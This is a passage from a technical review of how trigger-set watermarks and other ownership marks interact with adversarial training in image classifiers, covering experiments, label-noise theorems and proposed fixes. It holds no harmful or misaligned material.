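Lower clean accuracy does not explain all of the fall in robust accuracy, because the ratio of robust to clean accuracy also fell, from 79% to 64% on FashionMNIST and from 93% to 83% on CIFAR-10 (using the 88% baseline). Szyller and Asokan thought larger networks were unlikely to help because theirs had already reached a low training loss, but they tested only one network on each dataset.

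No one seems to have independently replicated Szyller and Asokan's results. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, proposed rules for predicting which defences conflict and checked them against eight known combinations. They took six of the eight outcomes from Szyller and Asokan's paper without rerunning the experiments. They also describe adversarial training as suppressing the trigger set, although in the original results the trigger set survived and robust accuracy fell.

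Duddu and colleagues ran a related test with a different kind of mark. The owner's service deliberately gives a few wrong answers, and a stolen copy trained on those answers learns the mark. Combining this scheme with adversarial training did not reduce robust accuracy on FashionMNIST, which was 80.4%, compared with 76.6% for adversarial training alone. But the owner's model never trains on the wrong answers, so this result does not test whether planting a trigger set makes a model less robust. Repeating the original experiment with AutoAttack and an unmarked network trained in the same way would be a much better test, and Szyller and Asokan have published their code.

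## Why planted examples weaken robustness, and how to avoid it

Researchers are still unsure why trigger sets made adversarially trained networks less robust. Szyller and Asokan suspected that networks represent planted images much like ordinary ones. Others blame wrong labels, which can create errors that an attacker can trigger with small changes to an image, or teach the network shortcuts. Redesigned watermarks have reduced the loss of robustness in early tests, but adversarial training can weaken some of them, and others may lead to false accusations.

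### Similar representations

Szyller and Asokan called the fall in robust accuracy surprising because they had chosen trigger images far from the training data. They conjectured that the trigger and training images are nevertheless close "in the weight manifold". They presumably meant that the network computes similar representations for both, since weights belong to the network and not to its inputs.

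A network's last layer can separate representations only with flat boundaries. If a stop sign labelled "frog" has a representation near those of trucks, the boundary between "frog" and "truck" has to pass through the gap between them, and a small perturbation could move a truck across it. Random labels could cause this at many of the boundaries between classes.

The conjecture is plausible but untested. Szyller and Asokan did not measure distances between representations, and the evidence they cited for the similarity came from mislabelled ordinary images, not traffic signs. An attacker also controls only the pixels, so a narrow gap between representations matters only if a small change to the pixels can move the representation across it.

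### Wrong labels within an attacker's reach

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, proved that fitting wrong labels can make any classifier vulnerable, whatever its design. Their theorem assumes that:

- there are two classes, and the input alone determines the true label;
- k balls of radius ρ together contain at least a share c₁ of the data, and each contains at least c₂/k;
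- each ball contains data from only one class;
- each of the m training labels is wrong with probability η, independently of the others;
- the classifier fits every training label, including the wrong ones.

If the training set is large enough, namely

m ≥ (k / (η·c₂)) · ln(k / p)

then with probability at least 1 − p, an attacker with a budget of 2ρ can cause errors on at least a share c₁ of the data.

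The proof first bounds the chance that a given ball contains no mislabelled example. Each training example lands in that ball with a wrong label with probability at least ηc₂/k, so the chance that none of the m examples does is at most (1 − ηc₂/k)ᵐ, which the condition on m keeps below p/k. Summing over all k balls, the chance that at least one has no mislabelled example is at most p, so every ball probably contains one. Any two points in a ball of radius ρ are at most 2ρ apart, so an attacker can move any input in the ball to the mislabelled example, where the classifier gives the wrong answer.

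For example, suppose 100 balls each hold 1% of the data and 1% of labels are wrong. Then about 76,000 training examples, about 760 of them mislabelled, are enough to make every input vulnerable with 95% probability.

The theorem does not explain the fall that Szyller and Asokan measured. A planted traffic sign lies outside every ball that contains an animal photograph. Mislabelled photographs would also be too far away at Szyller and Asokan's CIFAR-10 budget of ten levels, since Yang and colleagues found no pair of images with different labels closer than about 32 levels, even when the labels were random.

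### What the theorem needs from the data and the network

Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, removed the assumption of dense, single-class balls. Their result applies to any bounded, closed region that contains a share μ of the data, where N is the number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover the region. If m is at least (8N/(μη)) · ln(2N/p), then with probability 1 − p every classifier that fits the training set has adversarial risk of at least μ/4 at budget ρ.

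This generality requires a large N, which can grow exponentially with the number of pixels. By Paleka and Sanyal's rough estimate, covering all possible handwritten digits at a budget of 0.2 would require at least 10⁷⁸⁴ training examples, whereas the harm appears in experiments with 50,000.

Without further assumptions, no theorem that covers all classifiers can do much better. Paleka and Sanyal proved that, for data spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions with d large, some classifier fits about 1.01ᵈ examples, including mislabelled ones, and is still robust almost everywhere. For d = 3,072, that is about 2 × 10¹³ examples.

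The location of the wrong labels also matters. In another of their examples, half the data lie in a few common groups and half in many rare groups, all far apart. Wrong labels spread evenly over the data make every fitted classifier vulnerable, but the same number confined to the rare groups can be almost harmless, because each one affects only the few inputs near it. A trigger set of traffic signs is an extreme case of wrong labels confined in this way.

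Real networks may still form larger pockets than they need to. Paleka and Sanyal illustrate this with data on a line in a plane. One type of classifier surrounds each mislabelled point with a tiny interval and remains robust. Another can only form T-shaped regions, which are narrow where they cross the line but wide above it, so an attacker can push many correctly classified points upwards into the wide part. If networks behave similarly, a pocket around a traffic sign could extend much closer to the animal photographs than the sign itself is.

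Experiments with wrong labels support the link to vulnerability. Sanyal and colleagues trained a network on noisy copies of one handwritten 0 and one handwritten 1, with some labels swapped. With enough noise in the images, the network fitted the swapped labels and still made almost no test errors, but it became much easier to attack. In a two-dimensional projection of the representations, most adversarial examples lay near mislabelled training images of the opposite class. Adversarial examples were also much rarer early in training, before the network had fitted the wrong labels.

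Paleka and Sanyal then compared human labelling mistakes with random errors. They used ordinary training for two networks on CIFAR-10, each with about 9% of the training labels wrong. The network trained with human mistakes was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels, while the one trained with random errors was clearly less robust. The images that people mislabelled also had higher memorisation scores, which fits the idea that errors among unusual images do less harm.

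A network can still fit most wrong labels under adversarial training, so the training does not by itself remove the problem. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of a handwritten-digit dataset and trained a network adversarially at a budget of 0.3. The network misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels. With 60,000 training images and ten classes, about 8,100 of the random labels would have been wrong, so the network still fitted roughly seven in eight of the wrong labels. This is consistent with the survival of Szyller and Asokan's trigger sets.

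### Shortcuts

A shortcut is an easily learned cue that predicts the label in training but is unrelated to the object in the picture. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reliable Model Watermarking* that every trigger set with wrong labels teaches shortcuts to the network, and that attackers can exploit these without knowing the set's secret images.

The study compared four watermarks on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, using ResNet-18 networks. One attack applied the same pattern of up to 200 changed pixels (less than 0.5% of the image) to every image. The other chose up to 50 pixels (less than 0.1%) separately for each image.

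| Watermark | Trigger images | Clean accuracy | Success of shared pattern | Success of separate changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.3% | 2.4% | 32.4% |
| EWE | pattern on one class, labelled as another | 95.9% | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| RS | pattern on one class, labelled as another | 97.2% | 71.0% | 72.5% |
| MEA | blends of images from two classes | 87.9% | 67.1% | 80.1% |
| MBW | random wrong labels, no pattern | 89.8% | 12.3% | 38.9% |

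The evidence of shortcuts is strong for EWE and RS, which tie a pattern to one class. Attacks from the watermark's source class to its target class succeeded 80.8% of the time with EWE and 75.2% with RS, compared with 8.4% in unmarked networks. Even untargeted attacks on the EWE networks tended to end in the target class.

MBW is closest to a trigger set with random labels, and it did the least damage. Random labels give the network no general rule to learn, because looking like a traffic sign does not predict any one animal. But MBW also trains adversarially on its trigger images, which could have limited the damage. Zhu and colleagues computed a pattern from its mislabelled images that fooled the network far more often than random noise did. This is weak evidence of a shortcut, because optimised patterns also fool unmarked networks more often than random noise does.

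Most of these networks had ordinary training. When Zhu and colleagues adversarially trained both an MBW network and an unmarked one on the main data, the MBW network remained less robust throughout training. They tested robustness with only five steps of PGD, so the gap could differ under a stronger attack.

They also cite Paleka and Sanyal for the claim that memorising any wrong label undermines robustness. That claim is too broad, because in Paleka and Sanyal's own examples some classifiers can fit isolated wrong labels with almost no loss of robustness.

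### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could adversarially train copies of one network with the same number of planted images but different images and labels. The explanations predict different falls in robust accuracy:

| Planted images | Similar representations | Label-noise theorem | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, random labels | large fall | no fall | small fall |
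| Traffic signs, all labelled "frog" | smaller fall | no fall | large fall, with many attacks ending in "frog" |
| Main-task photographs, random wrong labels | large fall | fall only at test images within reach | small fall |

The most informative comparison would be between the two sets of traffic signs. Giving every sign the same label should reduce the harm if random labels cause it by crowding many boundaries, but increase it if the network learns a shortcut.

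A second test could keep the signs' labels but add a training term that moves their representations away from those of animals. If the similarity causes the loss of robustness, robustness should recover. Both tests would need AutoAttack and a control network trained to give every class equal probability on the signs. The control would separate the effect of the labels from the effect of adding unusual images.

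### Watermarks with a larger perturbation budget

In *Elevating Defenses*, Thakkar, Zizzo and Maffeis (2023) attribute the fall in robustness to the network overfitting its out-of-distribution trigger set, which shifts the decision boundary. Their remedy is to replace the traffic signs with strongly perturbed training images. These watermark images resemble the adversarial examples already in the training data but are made with a larger perturbation budget.

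This method first trains a robust network and runs PGD on it to create the watermark images, then trains the final network on these images and on ordinary adversarial examples. A robust network can usually withstand perturbations slightly larger than its training budget but fails on much larger ones, so a network that gives the owner's labels for images with much larger perturbations stands out. For handwritten digits, the training budget was 0.25 and the watermark budget was 0.4. For FashionMNIST, they were 0.15 and 0.3.

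| Measure | Digits | FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy, no watermark | 92.8% | 71.0% |
| Robust accuracy, out-of-distribution trigger set | 88.4% | 57.8% |
| Robust accuracy, larger-budget watermark | 92.0% | 65.8% |
| Watermark labels matched, out-of-distribution trigger set | 100% | 100% |
| Watermark labels matched, larger-budget watermark | 100% | 93% |

The results with the out-of-distribution trigger set partly replicate Szyller and Asokan's result on two of their three datasets. The new watermark recovered most of the lost robustness on digits and about 60% of it on FashionMNIST.

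It also survived theft better. When a thief trained a copy on the network's answers to ordinary queries, the copy matched 54% of the watermark labels on digits and 56% on FashionMNIST, compared with 6% and 8% for the out-of-distribution trigger sets.

The main weakness is the risk of false accusations. Thakkar and colleagues treat a match rate above 50% as success, but an unrelated network trained with a larger budget might exceed that rate because it is more robust. The *DAWN* formula cannot rule this out because it assumes that the labels are chosen at random and that an unrelated model matches them only by luck.

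On digits, a watermark image can lie within 0.4 of its original, which is less than twice the training budget. Giving it a different label would make the two conflict under the 2ε condition, but keeping the original label would avoid this. Thakkar and colleagues tested only small greyscale images. Colour photographs may leave less room for a larger budget, because networks already lose much of their clean accuracy at 16/255.

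### Hard images with correct labels

Zhu and colleagues avoid wrong labels. They use a diffusion model, which turns random noise into pictures, to generate images that people can easily recognise but ordinary classifiers get wrong. The owner trains the network to classify some of these images correctly, and this unusual ability serves as the mark.

An unrelated model may also classify some of these images correctly, so Zhu and colleagues set aside a control group of similar images that the marked network still gets wrong. The watermark score is a suspect model's accuracy on the trigger set minus its accuracy on the control group. A suspect that gets 90% of the trigger set and 20% of the control group right would score 70 points, while an unrelated model that gets 95% of both right would score zero. Unmarked networks scored between −1 and 0.2 points in the experiments.

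A copied network does not automatically learn the original's responses to trigger images, because a thief's queries rarely include those images. Zhu and colleagues therefore train the original network to give similar outputs when small patches of an image are missing, and they soften its output probabilities so that these reveal more about how it ranks the classes. They also favour parameters around which the watermark loss stays low, so that small changes to the parameters do not erase the watermark.

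On Imagenette, the watermarked network had 98.0% clean accuracy. The shared-pattern attack succeeded 2.5% of the time, almost the same as without a watermark. The attack using separate changes succeeded 21.2% of the time, compared with 32.4% without a watermark. Copies trained on the network's answers scored 88 points on CIFAR-10, 83 on CIFAR-100 and 68 on Imagenette.

Adversarial training can still damage the watermark. After a thief's adversarial fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the score fell to about 56 points, although MBW and MEA did worse, keeping 25% and 32% of their labels. The robustness tests used networks with ordinary training and attacks that changed a few pixels, so they do not show how the method would combine with adversarial training from the start. A thief could also lower the score by improving the copy until it classifies the control images correctly too.

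### Triggers that resemble ordinary data

Making trigger images more like the main data does not help if their labels are still wrong. EWE brings the representations of trigger images and ordinary images closer together, and MEA does something similar with its blended images. Both were among the most vulnerable watermarks in the Imagenette tests.

Zhu and colleagues explain part of this with a deliberately crude watermark. They relabelled ordinary CIFAR-100 photographs from one class as another and trained the network on them after every batch. The watermark survived copying extremely well because the network had begun to misclassify similar photographs, and the copy learned those errors. In the extreme case, the network misclassified almost the whole class, but overall accuracy fell by only about one percentage point because each class is 1% of the test set.

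The MBW and MEA watermarks also survive copying partly because marking damages the network's decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, the networks marked with MBW and MEA classified only 88.5% and 95.3% of their own training images correctly. When the researchers removed the misclassified images from the thief's queries, the share of watermark labels the copy matched fell from 78.6% to 53.4% for MBW and from 87.8% to 30.4% for MEA.

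*ArmSSL* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) watermarks encoders, which are networks that learn representations from unlabelled data and that other developers build classifiers on. It hides the unusually tight cluster that trigger images often form, which a thief can look for to remove the watermark. In two earlier schemes, the representations of trigger images had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 to each other, compared with 0.85 for ordinary images of one class.

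ArmSSL adds a secret pattern to some images and trains the encoder with four aims:

- The representations of an image with and without the pattern should be at right angles, so that the owner can detect the difference.
- The representations of images with the pattern should move towards the centres of several other groups of ordinary images, so that they do not cluster together.
- Their overall distribution should match that of ordinary images. The method projects both sets onto random directions, sorts the values and reduces the differences.
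- Ordinary images should keep the representations they had in the original encoder.

To check a suspect classifier, the owner tests whether adding the pattern changes its output probabilities by more than a set amount. The p-values were all below 10⁻¹⁶ for classifiers built on four types of marked encoder, and at least 0.89 for unmarked encoders. The watermark usually lowered clean accuracy by less than three points.

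Jiang and colleagues call their method, ArmSSL, adversarially robust, meaning that it resists attempts to detect or remove the watermark. Their results do not show whether the encoder resists adversarial examples. If Szyller and Asokan's conjecture is correct, ArmSSL might even make such attacks easier, because it is designed to move marked images among ordinary ones.

### Predicting which defences conflict

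Duddu and colleagues developed a rule to predict conflicts without training any models. Given two defences in the order a developer applies them, it asks up to four questions:

1. Do both act at the same stage, whether before, during or after training? If so, go to question 2; otherwise, go to question 3.
2. Does the second defence change the whole model or all the training data? If so, predict a conflict, because it may undo the first. If not, predict no conflict.
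3. Does the first defence rely on a weakness, as a watermark may rely on a backdoor? If not, predict no conflict.
4. Does the second defence reduce that weakness, even unintentionally? If so, predict a conflict; otherwise, predict none.

The rule predicts that a trigger set will conflict with subsequent adversarial training, because the owner plants the images before training, the watermark relies on a backdoor, and Duddu and colleagues assume that adversarial training suppresses backdoors. Szyller and Asokan also concluded that the two conflict, but the rule's explanation is doubtful. Their trigger sets survived, and Weng and colleagues found that adversarial training can even strengthen backdoors.

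On eight pairs from earlier research, the rule correctly identified four of the five compatible pairs and all three conflicting ones. This gives a balanced accuracy of 90%, the average of 80% and 100%. A simpler rule, which predicts a conflict only when two defences act at the same stage, scored 40%. The first rule's one mistake was to predict a conflict between radioactive data and differentially private training, which work together.

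Duddu and colleagues used earlier research to refine the rule, so those eight pairs are not an independent test. On 30 previously untested pairs, the refined rule had a balanced accuracy of 86%, compared with 36% for the simpler rule. This makes it useful for deciding which combinations to test first. But it gives only a yes or no for each type of defence and ignores clean accuracy. Thakkar and colleagues found that changing the watermark's perturbation budget might reduce a conflict, which the rule cannot predict.

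### A theorem about watermarks and defences

Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) asked in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* whether some learning tasks rule out watermarks or defences. They proved that every learnable task allows at least one of a watermark, an adversarial defence and a transferable attack. Their definitions describe exchanges between two parties with limited computing resources, Alice and Bob. Let r be the highest acceptable error rate for a model, such as 1%.

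- **Watermark.** Alice trains a model with error at most r and gives it to Bob with a set of test inputs. Someone with Alice's resources who trains independently can answer the test with error at most 2r, but Bob, starting from her model, cannot. Bob also cannot distinguish the test inputs from ordinary ones.
- **Adversarial defence.** Bob trains a model with error at most r and shows it to Alice, who sends him inputs. Either the model's error on them is at most 7r, or Bob detects the attack. He must not raise the alarm on ordinary inputs.
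- **Transferable attack.** Alice sends inputs that look ordinary to Bob but on which his error exceeds 2r, whatever model he trains within his resources. Bob has enough resources to learn a model with error at most r on ordinary inputs.

With r = 1%, an owner would therefore accuse a suspect whose error on the test inputs exceeded 2%.

The theorem limits how much computation each side can use, measured by circuit size. If learning the task takes a circuit of size S, the watermark is secure only against thieves with circuits much smaller than √S/log S, and the defence works against attackers with the same limit. When S is 10¹², √S/log S is only a few tens of thousands. In a transferable attack, both sides can have circuits of size S.

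The proof treats watermarking as a game between owners who design watermarks and thieves who try to remove them. If the thieves have a good enough strategy, Bob can use it as a defence. He trains a model, runs the removal strategy on the inputs he receives, and flags them if the strategy detects an attack or its answers differ too often from his model's. If the thieves have no such strategy, Alice has test inputs that they cannot answer. These inputs give her a watermark if an independently trained model can answer them, and a transferable attack otherwise.

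The theorem allows a task to have both a watermark and a defence, and Głuch and colleagues give examples. Their examples have bounded VC dimension, which means there is a limit to how many inputs the possible labelling rules can label in every combination. All tasks with bounded VC dimension have a defence, even against attackers with unlimited computing power, and some also have a watermark that is secure against fast thieves.

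Transferable attacks also exist, but the example relies on cryptography. Half the inputs in the task are encrypted. The attacker encrypts points close to the decision boundary, where Bob's model is most likely to be wrong, and Bob cannot tell them from other encrypted inputs. Głuch and colleagues proved that any task with a transferable attack gives rise to a cryptographic tool consisting of two kinds of data that differ greatly but that a party with limited computing power cannot tell apart. Such tasks must therefore be computationally hard in this sense, but the theorem does not show whether sorting photographs is one of them.

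The definitions also differ from the methods that Szyller and Asokan combined. The theorem requires test inputs to look ordinary, but their trigger sets contain inputs that are easy to recognise as unusual, such as a traffic sign sent to an animal classifier. The theorem's defence may also just detect an attack, whereas an adversarially trained model has to classify the attacked input correctly. The theorem therefore neither predicts nor explains the fall in robust accuracy.

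The theorem is also of limited use for choosing a defence. Głuch and colleagues suggest that if an attacker can use T units of computation, a defender should need about T² if a defence exists. They say that a failed attempt with T² units is evidence of a transferable attack. However, the theorem proves that these strategies exist without giving a practical way to find them, so the failure of one method does not show that no defence exists. Even if there were no defence, the task might allow a watermark instead of a transferable attack.
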